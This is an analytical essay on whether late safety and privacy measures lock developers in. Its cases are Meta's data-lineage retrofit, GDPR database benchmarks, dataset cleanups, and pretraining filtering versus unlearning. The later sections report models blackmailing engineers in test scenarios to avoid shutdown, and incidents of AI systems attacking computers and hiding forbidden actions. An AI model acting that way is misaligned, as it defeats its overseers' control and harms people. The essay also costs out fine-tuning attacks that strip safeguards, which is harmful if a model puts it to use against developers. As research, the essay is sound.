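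Old and new parts must also be able to work together. Google says that Android does not need to discard its existing code, and it has funded tools that let Rust and C++ call each other, along with a $1 million grant to the Rust Foundation. Without such tools, every new Rust component would have required rewriting the components it connects to.

Microsoft's consumer identity system did not meet the condition at all. Its main weakness was the way it managed keys, which fixing bugs in the surrounding code could not have corrected. The 2016 key became more dangerous each year it stayed valid. Other services continued to depend on the old scheme, so new development made the problem bigger, whereas in Android it made the problem smaller. In a case like Microsoft's, a late adopter does have to retrofit the old system, and the work grows the longer it waits.

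Early choices therefore raise the cost of adding protection later mainly where many other parts of the software depend on them. A company that has accumulated ordinary flaws can start late and still do well if it changes how it builds software from then on and has several years to improve. AI developers might need less time because they regularly replace whole models, as long as the old model's problems don't carry over through the new model's training data.

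## Privacy: when nobody recorded where the data came from

A developer who replaces a model may still train the new one on the old data, and if nobody recorded where that data came from, it is hard to know what to leave out. Companies that hold personal data have struggled with this problem for longer than AI developers. The ways a company may use a piece of data often depend on what it told the user when it collected the data.

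Privacy by design is the principle that engineers should build the protection of personal data into a system from the start. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada, developed it from the 1990s onwards. Even its advocates expected many systems to need fixing after they were built. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario wrote that many existing systems dated from when storage became cheap, reflected a "more is better" philosophy and needed updating.

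A related principle, purpose limitation, allows a company to use personal data only for the purposes it stated when collecting it. Facebook once asked users for a phone number to protect their accounts, then also used the numbers to suggest friends and target advertising. These additional uses involved no security breach. They were wrong only because of what Facebook had told users, and a phone number contains no record of that.

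Both principles became law in the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR) in 2016, purpose limitation in Article 5 and protection by design in Article 25. The duty in Article 25 starts when a company decides how it will process data, though the company may take the cost into account. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the law, says the duty also covers systems built before the GDPR. Enforcement began in May 2018, so companies with old systems had about two years' notice of the deadline.

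### Why a lost record differs from an expensive repair

With enough time and money, Microsoft's engineers could in principle find every service that relied on their old identity system. But a lost record of where data came from may be impossible to reconstruct. Suppose a company collects some phone numbers for account security and others for finding friends, and an engineer merges the two lists into a single column without noting which list each number came from. If both original lists are gone, adding engineers won't help separate the numbers, because nothing in a phone number shows why it was collected.

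The company can still ask every user again, delete the whole column, or treat every number as though its owner gave it only for security. Each option has a drawback, and none recovers the lost information. Asking again works only for users who still have accounts and reply.

Some trace of where the data came from often survives elsewhere. Meta (2025), the company that owns Facebook, gives the example of a 64-bit integer that could be a timestamp or a user's ID. Software that looks only at the number may misclassify it, but an engineer who finds the program that wrote it can usually tell which it is. Recovering this information therefore depends on the surrounding code, documents and people still being available. These tend to disappear over time, so delay can make recovery harder or even impossible.

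### What Facebook's engineers could not promise

In 2021, privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team wrote an internal document about new privacy laws facing the company. They wrote that they had built "systems with open borders" and compared user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake. They could not "confidently make controlled policy changes or external commitments" about keeping certain data away from certain uses, although regulators expected them to. The technology news site Motherboard obtained the document and reported on it in 2022.

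A Facebook spokesperson replied that it was "simply inaccurate" to conclude that the company was breaking the law, because the engineers had not described its extensive processes and controls. Two other employees told Motherboard that Facebook did not yet have technical control over every piece of data but had some mechanisms, such as a flag that stays attached to data whose owner has opted out of its use for advertising.

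These statements can all be true, because a company may comply by having people review each use of data even if it lacks software that enforces the rules automatically. The engineers were also asking for investment, which gave them a reason to overstate the problem. I would therefore treat the document as good evidence about the state of the systems but rather weak evidence about legal compliance.

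A former employee told the site that because the mess would be so expensive to fix, Facebook could plausibly claim not to know what data it had, which gave it legal cover. This is one anonymous opinion, but if it is right, lock-in does not fully explain why the poor records persisted, because they were also useful to the company.

### Meta's retrofit, from checks to zones

Meta has described its repair in a series of engineering posts. Its engineers began with what they call point checks, such as a line of code that stops an advertising program from reading a certain field, or a list of the people and programs allowed to open a table. Such a list covers the whole table, so data for different purposes has to sit in separate tables. Once a permitted program copies the data elsewhere, the check doesn't protect the copy. Engineers also had to audit the checks again whenever the code changed.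 According to Meta, this approach stopped working when the company had to meet larger requirements that crossed dozens of systems.

So the engineers added data lineage, a record of where data came from and every place it has flowed. Staff first had to list the company's tables, logs and AI models, describe the structure of each, and label what each field contained, which Meta (2025) says took multiple years. Software could then compare what entered a system with what came out. If a user of Facebook's dating service enters "Buddhist" and the same word turns up in a log, the software records a link with high confidence. But if a program turns a list of two religions into the number 2, the software finds no match, and a person has to judge whether the data still counts as religious. The software traces data through the data warehouse by reading logged database queries, and into AI models by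 reading the configuration files that name the training data.

Engineers could see from the data lineage where to put the checks, but they still had to audit many tables one by one, and they learned of a forbidden transfer only after it had happened.

The third stage, Policy Zones, attaches the limits to the data. An engineer labels a table, for instance as messaging data, and a central list sets out what that label allows. Whenever a program reads the table, the system works out where the results are going and blocks any destination with looser limits. Write P(A) for the set of purposes that table A allows. Anything that a program computes from tables A and B must then satisfy

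P(output) ⊆ P(A) ∩ P(B)

Data computed from two sources may be used only for purposes that both sources allow. If source A allows safety research and advertising, while source B allows safety research and product analytics, a table that combines them may be used only for safety research. Engineers can apply this rule only if they know what each source allows. If nobody knows that for B, they have to either guess or treat B as allowing nothing, which makes anything computed from B unusable.

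Labels can also spread too far. A table may be restricted because it draws on messaging data, even though it holds nothing sensitive. Engineers can apply to reclassify such a table, under rules separate from the zones.

Adding a new limit to a working system takes several steps:

1. Engineers label the source data, and the software simulates which existing jobs the new limit would break.
2. Those jobs get a temporary exemption, so that products keep running.
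3. Engineers go through the exemptions one at a time. They label the destination, block the flow, or establish that no restricted data passes through it.
4. When none are left, they switch the zone from recording violations to preventing them.

For a complex requirement, this can take hundreds or thousands of engineers. Meta says the system now covers millions of datasets in its data warehouse and examines tens of millions of data flows a day. In 2025, the software still couldn't follow how some programs process data, so the company kept the data for those programs in separate silos.

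### What failed, and what it cost

*Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025), a talk by a Meta engineer, describes three early designs that let the team build faster at first but later needed a redesign. One passed policies automatically from each service to the next, another used a single policy for every privacy requirement, and the third ran all checks at one chokepoint in front of every data store. The first policy language could express very fine distinctions, but engineers struggled to understand why it had blocked them. The checks also used far too much computing power until the team made them ten times more efficient. Asking every team to report its own lineage went slowly, so the privacy engineers wrote shared code libraries that reported it for them.

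I doubt that starting late caused most of these failures. A company that tried the same thing in its first year might well have chosen an overcomplicated policy language too, though it would have had fewer systems to convert afterwards. Starting late more clearly added the years of labelling and the work of fixing data flows that already broke the new limits. Meta admits that the whole effort took more investment than it had planned.

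Meta's published costs cover its entire privacy programme, including product reviews and tools for users, and the company gives no separate figure for Policy Zones. In January 2024, *Investing in Privacy* (Protti, 2024) reported that Meta had spent $5.5 billion since 2019 and had more than 3,000 people in privacy teams. A year later, *Reflecting on Meta's $8 Billion Investment in Privacy* (Protti, 2025) put the total at more than $8 billion. Michel Protti runs the programme, and a company that wants to show regulators its effort has a reason to report a large number.

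The spending began under outside pressure, when Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, in 2019. The settlement required the company to pay a $5 billion fine, change how it built products and set up a new privacy organisation within 180 days. In Meta's *Privacy Progress Update*, Protti says the company realised that summer that it needed "an order of magnitude greater investment in privacy".

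That timing is evidence against lock-in as the reason Meta started late. Its systems were no easier to repair in 2019 than in 2016, when the GDPR's deadline was already public, and the company had the money in both years. But the consequences of doing nothing had changed. Two years into the programme, Meta's advertising engineers still could not promise that data would be used only for its stated purpose. The accumulated systems therefore seem to explain the length of the repair better than its late start.

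Later products get some of the benefit without repeating the work. When Meta built AI features for its smart glasses, it could use its existing lineage system to trace a user's interactions from the web servers to the training jobs and the resulting models. According to Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025), a training job on protected data starts only if every dataset it uses is permitted for that purpose. The increasing returns in Arthur's model favour the safeguard here, because each system added makes the next one easier to protect.

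Language models are now reducing the work of labelling. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) describes a classifier in which fixed rules settle about 85 percent of cases and a language model handles the rest, using roughly 400 times as much computation per case. The model therefore accounts for almost 99 percent of the computation, so the engineers keep turning its stable answers into new rules. Most of the errors came from weak or missing evidence rather than badly worded instructions. In one case the classifier took a field called "age" for a person's age, when it recorded how long a cache should keep a file. Rewording the instructions did not reliably help, but the error went away when the engineers also supplied the code that defined the field and the lineage of the data. AI can thus reduce the work of reconstructing a missing record, but only where evidence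 of it survives.

### Adding privacy to an ordinary database

The effect of a much smaller retrofit can be measured. In *Understanding and Benchmarking the Impact of GDPR on Database Systems*, Shastri, Banakar and colleagues (2019) modified three widely used databases to meet a strict reading of the GDPR, adding encryption, access control, expiry dates, a log of every operation and a way to search by purpose or by person. They then compared the speed of the modified and unmodified versions on a standard set of database tasks. They also wrote a new test, GDPRbench, which imitates requests from customers, regulators and the companies that collect and process data.

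| Database | Size of the change | Slowdown on standard tasks | Storage per byte of personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | About 120 lines of code | 5 times | 3.5 bytes |
| PostgreSQL | About 30 lines of scripts | 2 times | 5.95 bytes |
| System-C, an unnamed commercial product | Mostly settings | 2 to 3 times | Not reported |

All the changes and preliminary tests took about two person-months. One change was a local repair of the kind that takes little work however late it is made. Redis removes expired records by checking 20 at random every tenth of a second, and with 128,000 records in the database it took nearly three hours to clear the expired ones. The researchers made it check the whole list instead, and the delay fell below one second even with a million records.

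The slowdown came mainly from logging. In Redis, encryption cut the speed by about 10 percent, expiry checks by 20 percent and logging by 70 percent. Together these would leave 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.22 of the original speed, a little under a fivefold slowdown, which is close to what the researchers measured with everything switched on. But a database designed for privacy from the start would also have to log every read. Shastri and colleagues had no purpose-built system to compare with, and they did not try to optimise the ones they had modified. Their figures therefore measure the slowdown when someone adds protection in the simplest way, and how much of it is due to adding protection late remains unknown.

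The experiment also leaves out the problem that took Meta years. GDPRbench generates its own records, and each arrives with its purpose, owner, expiry date and source already filled in. Real companies often had no such entries to load. After the GDPR took effect, Google and Facebook cut off advertising exchanges that could not verify that their personal data was legal, and no faster database would have helped those exchanges. Others found a way around the retrofit. *The New York Times* stopped showing personalised advertisements in Europe, so it no longer needed to control the data behind them. (What privacy law did to startups is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

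### The same problem in AI training data

D. Sculley and colleagues at Google had warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that machine learning would make hidden dependencies worse. They pointed out that standard tools can list which pieces of code depend on one another, but few tools at the time did the same for data. One team might publish a model's predictions in a shared log, and another might start using them as input without telling the first. The first team then can't change its model without breaking something it doesn't know about. They called such users "undeclared consumers". Their account describes fairly well how a company loses track of its data without anyone deciding to, though they wrote from experience and measured nothing, and lineage systems like Meta's have since filled part of the gap.

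Data is also harder to remove after training, because a model doesn't store its sources as separate entries that someone could delete. The next section covers unlearning, the methods for removing knowledge from a finished model. Three cases show what happened when developers had to deal with bad data after training.

The FTC has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC alleged that it had misled users about the face recognition feature and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. In a 2021 settlement, the company agreed to delete those photos and the models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022, the agency obtained similar terms and a $1.5 million penalty from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's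 data without their parents' consent.

These orders show that the consequences of poor data practices can arrive late, but they don't establish lock-in. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said that it had already released a newer face recognition model that used no Ever customers' data, so it was evidently able to change its approach. Records do affect how much a developer loses, though. A developer who knows the source of every picture can remove the improper ones and retrain on the rest, while one who doesn't may have to discard everything.

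LAION-5B, an open dataset released in 2022, contains links to more than five billion images. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that over 3,200 of its entries were suspected of leading to child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them. LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it, and in August 2024 released a version with 2,236 suspect links removed. LAION could match its entries against child protection groups' lists of known material because it had kept the link for every image. Others who held copies of the old dataset could compare the two versions and delete the same entries.

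Nobody could do this for the models trained on LAION-5B. Developers had trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, on parts of the dataset and published its weights. Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on version 1.5, and the company Runway took down its copy in 2024, but anyone who had downloaded the model could keep using it. Many users also preferred version 1.5 to its successor, whose developers had filtered explicit images out of the training data, and hobbyists had built many add-ons for the older model. Fixing the problem late therefore took the dataset's owner modest effort, while the model's users came much closer to lock-in because each add-on made it more attractive to stay. The developers remained free to change course and trained the next model on cleaner data.

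The last case involves Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and a group of authors sued. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use under US copyright law, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement did not require it to destroy or retrain any model.

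At an assumed price of $30 a copy, buying those 480,000 books would have cost about $14 million before scanning, around one hundredth of the settlement. Acting late was therefore very expensive, but the expense was a legal penalty, not a rise in the cost of switching. Anthropic switched to buying printed books in bulk and scanning them in 2024, before the authors sued. Nothing in its older models or data prevented this, so the case shows that acting late can be expensive even without lock-in.

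It also shows why a developer might prefer not to keep good records. Alsup let the authors sue as a group over two pirate libraries that came with usable catalogues, but not over a third collection, Books3, whose contents were harder to match to particular works. A developer that records where its data came from can fix it later much more easily, but the records also give anyone who sues a list of what the developer took.

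## Training data and timing: whether a finished model can be made safe

A developer that finds its model has learned something dangerous can clean up the data and train a new model, or try to change the existing one. Changing the model takes far less computing power, so a late starter will usually try that first. Whether this is good enough depends on the change's durability, meaning whether it survives further training. Most models get further training. Customers fine-tune them, which means training them a little more on their own data, and developers keep adjusting them after release. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can also train it on any text they like.

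Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard withstands someone trying to remove it. Researchers measure it by how much further training it takes to restore an ability that the developer removed. They count that training in steps (single updates to the weights) or in tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads).

### Refusals, unlearning and filtering

Refusal training is the most familiar late measure. The developer trains a finished model on many harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines similar requests. This training doesn't remove the information the model would need to answer them.

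Unlearning is meant to damage the dangerous knowledge itself. A widely used method called RMU trains the model until its internal activity on dangerous text resembles a random pattern, while leaving its activity on other text unchanged. Another method, circuit breaking, pushes the activity on dangerous text in a direction unrelated to the original one. Both can be applied to a finished model.

Developers filter training data before pretraining, so filtering can't change a model that already exists. The developer runs software over the corpus to remove documents on a dangerous subject and trains on the rest, and the model never learns most of that subject. Because the software judges each document by its text, a developer can filter a corpus even if nobody recorded where it came from.

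### An early measure against late ones

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) directly compared filtering with unlearning. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on the whole corpus, and the others on versions without documents related to biological threats. The researchers then tested the models with a public set of multiple-choice questions, which experts had written as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer would score 46 percent on this set, so the team left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

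Their filter first searches documents for terms from a word list, and about 92 percent pass without further checks. In the second stage, a small language model sorts the rest into those to keep and those to remove. This stage used less than 1 percent as much computation as training. For most of the corpus, the team skipped this stage and removed everything the word list caught, which was 8.4 percent of documents. Even this cruder version did not noticeably reduce the models' abilities in other subjects.

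The researchers then applied two versions of circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Before any tampering, the early and late measures worked about equally well. When the team tampered with the models by training them on biology text, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models protected by the best late methods. In other researchers' experiments, late safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps.

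Circuit breaking also quickly stopped working when the team trained the models on harmless Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge that had been filtered out. For many developers this may matter more than deliberate tampering, because a customer who fine-tunes a model on company documents could accidentally remove a safeguard that was added late. O'Brien and colleagues quote an explanation from earlier research by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. A little more training can then remove the wrapper.

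A filtered model can still use dangerous information that appears in its prompt, for instance from a web search. Circuit breaking prevented this, and models with both protections did best across the range of attacks, though none of them withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text. A developer who filtered the data at the start would therefore still have reason to add circuit breaking later. Changing the data further, by mixing in deliberately false biology text, brought no convincing improvement over filtering alone.

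### Finer filters and larger models

Filtering out whole documents can discard a useful article because of one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual words and phrases instead. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens. During training, the model either read those tokens without learning to predict them or received a blank in their place.

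At the largest size, the model trained with blanks predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The model trained with document filtering did as well as an ordinary model trained with about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger than these.

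The factor of 7,000 describes how much medicine the model failed to learn, and its tamper resistance was much more modest. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to bring the 1.8-billion-parameter model back to normal on medical text after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. How well an early measure lasts therefore depends on the method as well as the timing.

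Some researchers worried that a model with no knowledge of a danger could not learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with blanks refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Developers who filter finely can evidently add refusals later, but coarse filtering may make that harder.

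### Training against the unwanted knowledge

Filtering is never complete, because a model still learns some of the subject from the text that remains. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) therefore used some of the removed documents as negative examples. They also chose medicine as a stand-in. They removed the most medical 20 percent of the corpus and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the ordinary training update, to make the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents.

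They then counted how many tokens of medical research text it took for each model to match one trained on everything. The table gives that number as a multiple of the number needed after document filtering alone.

| Parameters | RMU after pretraining | Token filtering | Suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 1.4 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 1.4 | 1.5 | 13.5 |
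| 1,030 million | 1.5 | 2.2 | 20.4 |

Unlearning after pretraining added little at any size, while the benefit of suppression grew quickly with size. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered, and used as much medical text for it as for suppression, so the amount of text does not explain the gap. But some of the gap may be due to the difference between RMU and gradient ascent rather than to timing. The team also changed some settings at the largest size to keep general performance comparable, so the growth with size is a little less certain.

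The side effects were limited. The suppressed models got worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine, and much less so at other subjects.

### What it costs to undo an early measure

At the largest model size, an attacker needed 100,000 tokens to undo filtering and 2.09 million to undo suppression. That is about 20 times as many, but only one ten-thousandth of the tokens used to pretrain the model.

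Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of this kind of attack in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences instead of words, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and some already leave viral data out of the training set as a precaution. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged.

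The researchers then trained the filtered models on the proteins they had withheld, which restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79 in computing time. They also estimated that one run of the attack in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50.

The next table compares the experiments. The costs for Glarou and Jaggi's models are calculated from Maiwald and colleagues' assumptions that an H100 chip costs $4 an hour and runs at about a third of its maximum speed.

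| Experiment | Early measure | Further training | Share of pretraining tokens | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Document filtering | 305 million tokens, the longest attack tried | 0.06% | $50 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion | Document filtering | 0.1 million tokens | 0.0005% | Under 1 cent |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion | Filtering and suppression | 2.09 million tokens | 0.01% | 4 cents |
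| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion | Removal of viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | 0.4% | $47 to $79 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because each team tested recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model also had limited medical knowledge even without filtering, so an attacker had little to restore. On medical exam questions, as opposed to medical text prediction, their suppressed model still scored lower than the filtered one when the attack ended. The prices exclude the work of finding suitable data and the skill needed to use it. This matters little for proteins, where most of the data is public, but it could matter a great deal for other subjects.

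It is unclear whether the amount of further training needed will become a real obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more of it, even as a share of pretraining, while Rathi and Radford found that the share fell as models grew. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams trained different kinds of model, and Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

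These experiments are good evidence that late safeguards are weaker than early ones when an attacker can retrain the model. But the early ones are also cheap to remove, at least from small models. A competent attacker with the right data could undo filtering for less than $100, so a developer who publishes a small model without filtering has probably lost less than the factor of 20 suggests. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the models or to the data may also be necessary.

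### Whether the earliest start is the best

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the very beginning of pretraining is the best time to start, as one might expect if early measures last longer than late ones. They used 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens. Instead of just deleting harmful web pages, they had another language model rewrite some to explain why the content was dangerous and turn the worst into harmful requests followed by refusals. In one version of the experiment, they also scattered a special tag through harmful text so that the model would learn to associate the two.

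One model was trained on this material from the start. Others were trained only on safe text until the material was introduced 20 or 60 percent of the way through training, and another was trained only on safe text throughout.

The best starting point depended on how the model generated text. Under ordinary sampling, which picks at random from the most likely next tokens, starting at 20 or 60 percent often produced the fewest harmful responses. The researchers then trained the models on mathematics problems, a common way to weaken safeguards by accident, and starting at 20 percent preserved the safeguards best.

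The result changed with safety-aware decoding, in which software tries several continuations at once and drops those most likely to lead to the harmful-content tag. A start at 0 percent was then usually best, probably because the model had spent longest learning what the tag meant. Consistent with this, its internal activity separated safe from harmful text most cleanly. But the later starts did better against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) that a computer had optimised for each model.

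Immediately after pretraining, the model that saw only safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. The apparent conflict with *Deep Ignorance* arises because O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model knew certain facts, while Sam and colleagues tested whether it would continue a harmful prompt. A model that knows little about a danger can still go along with a harmful request. Removing data therefore seems better suited to limiting specialist knowledge than to teaching good behaviour.

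Glarou and Jaggi varied when suppression began and also found some advantage in waiting. In their model with 521 million parameters, starting at 60 percent of training made the attacker use 16 times as many tokens as filtering alone did, compared with 13.5 times when starting at 0 percent. The early start kept about 85 percent of the resistance and did less damage to biology. In the model with 224 million parameters, it kept only 60 percent. One explanation they offer is that a small model needs more training before its medical knowledge is separate enough from its other knowledge to target cleanly, while larger models reach that point sooner.

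Neither comparison of starting times reproduces the situation of a real late adopter. Before the intervention began, Sam and colleagues had trained their models only on safe text, and Glarou and Jaggi had trained theirs only on filtered text. A company that first thinks about safety 60 percent of the way through training has normally been using unfiltered text until then. The closest test is a small one by Glarou and Jaggi, who trained a 113-million-parameter model on unfiltered text and began suppression after 60 percent of training. An attacker still had to do extra training to restore the medical knowledge, but suppression combined with filtering gave a much better balance between resistance and general ability. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that filtering matters more in larger models, which may have room to keep the knowledge despite the suppression. In Sam and colleagues' experiment, the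 models that started the intervention earlier also trained on more safety material in total, though models trained on more of it were not consistently safer. Still, the two experiments are evidence against the rule that every measure works best from the first day, so a developer could reasonably plan to start some measures partway through.

### What late training can do

The clearest weakness of late measures is that further training can restore the knowledge they removed. But many safety problems concern behaviour rather than knowledge. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its own and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that greatly reduced this behaviour in models that had already finished pretraining.

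They concluded that the company's safety training had gaps because it consisted mostly of ordinary chats, while the scenarios had the model acting on its own with tools. They think the model responded to these unfamiliar situations by drawing on what it had absorbed in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Early data apparently can keep influencing a model in situations that later training doesn't cover.

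Training the model on about 30 million tokens of similar scenarios in which it behaved well reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with 85 million tokens it fell to about 1 percent. The researchers then tried conversations in which a user, rather than the model, faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these worked as well as the 85 million, and the resulting model also did better on a broader test of behaviour.

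Another late method was to train the model on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, together with stories about AI systems that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although none of the stories was about blackmail. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic has applied these techniques to every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the blackmail tests and others like them.

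That kind of durability is easier to achieve than resistance to an attack. The reinforcement learning in the experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the earlier training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained their models in the opposite direction. Anthropic may need the easier kind most, because it keeps its weights private and outsiders can't freely retrain its models.

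Other research suggests that late measures are becoming more flexible and need fewer resources. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about their intended values after pretraining but before the usual safety training. Two models with identical safety training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The best methods worked on a separate test and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each.

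Anthropic's experience since then has been less reassuring. Jack Lindsey of its interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He said efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned recent incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

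The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious approach, training on scenarios like those in the test, improved behaviour on the test but not much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. They discovered their better methods by trial and error, and they say they do not fully understand why some of them work. Late training can therefore improve behaviour well beyond its own examples, but developers can't yet count on it. These results also don't show that earlier training would have done better, since Anthropic did not compare them with the results of spreading the same material through pretraining.

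### The price of starting again

When late measures are not good enough, the remaining option is to repeat the pretraining. A common rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to predict each token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

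6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

Fine-tuning the same model on 1 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Retraining it from scratch takes 15,000 times as much computation. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume, the full run would cost about $21 million and occupy 10,000 H100 chips for three weeks, while the fine-tune would cost about $1,400. Neither cost includes staff, failed attempts or the testing that a new model needs.

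The same prices give a rough cost for adding filtering late. O'Brien and colleagues used 80 chips for a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, to filter 550 billion tokens. At that speed, filtering 15 trillion tokens would take about 79,000 chip-hours and cost about $310,000. A developer who trains first and later wants the same protection in the same model must also pay another $21 million for retraining, about 66 times the cost of filtering. Software textbooks claimed a similarly steep rise in the cost of late fixes, which Menzies and colleagues could not find in ordinary projects, but it is plausible here because the fix means repeating nearly all the original work.

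Some early choices also give a developer more options later. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training. The developer can remove that part before a general release and keep the complete version for trusted users, but only if it planned for this before pretraining.

### Each new model is a chance to start again

Few developers would repeat a training run just to clean its data, but they can filter the data for their next base model, the product of pretraining on which the later stages build. Large developers regularly train new base models anyway to improve performance. They would therefore have spent the $21 million in any case, and filtering costs the same $310,000 that it would have cost the first time. Because they started late, they had a period of weaker protection, along with whatever harm occurred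 in it. On this reasoning, lock-in from training data should last about one model generation, much as Google could make Android safer by changing only how it wrote new code.

Developers increasingly use existing models to write and grade training data for new ones, so a developer that doesn't check these models could pass their faults on to the next one. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write their examples because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the behaviour they were trying to remove. They also tried selecting examples with the model Anthropic used at the time to score responses in training, and got worse results, apparently because it was a poor judge of these situations. But replacing a model that writes or grades data costs far less than repeating a training run.

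Companies that build on another developer's base model are in a weaker position because they never had the training data and so can't filter it. They have to rely on late measures or wait for their supplier to train a better model.

Lock-in is also a limited explanation for developers that do train their own models, because they can start again with each new model. If a company trains three base models in a row on unfiltered text, the cost of retraining the first cannot explain why the third is unfiltered. The company must have had another reason, such as doubts about the benefit, worries about performance or a lack of interest.

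Published weights are the exception because nobody can recall them. Developers can filter an open model's data only before they pretrain that model, and experiments so far suggest that even this would only delay a determined attacker.

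## Buildings, hardware and monitoring: measures that take years to put in place

A developer can correct its training data when it trains the next model, but some protections take longer to put in place than a model takes to train. Lead time, the time between deciding on a measure and having it in operation, is a different problem from retrofit cost. A long lead time leaves a late developer unprotected in the meantime, even if the measure costs no more than it would have earlier.

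Suppose a company needs a building that can protect a model from foreign spies. The building takes three years to finish, and in two years the company will have a model worth stealing. Count time in years from today, and write d for the date of the decision, L for the lead time and T for the date when the need arises. The time without protection is

gap = d + L − T

or zero if that number is negative. If the company decides today, the gap is 0 + 3 − 2 = 1 year. If it decides a year from now, the gap is two years. To be ready on time, it would have had to decide a year ago. When the need arises, a company that decided today has a building site, and a company that never decided has nothing, but their models are equally easy to steal.

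A company can shorten some lead times by spending more, for example by paying builders to work nights. But lead times can also grow while the company waits. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a prediction that deliveries of generators and transformers from China will slow.

Lead time can explain only a limited delay. The company in the example needs three years to catch up, so if it is still unprotected after ten, something else must have delayed the decision. But if someone steals the model's weights while the company is unprotected, the loss is permanent, because whoever copies the weights can run and retrain the model as if the developer had published it.

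### Five levels of security

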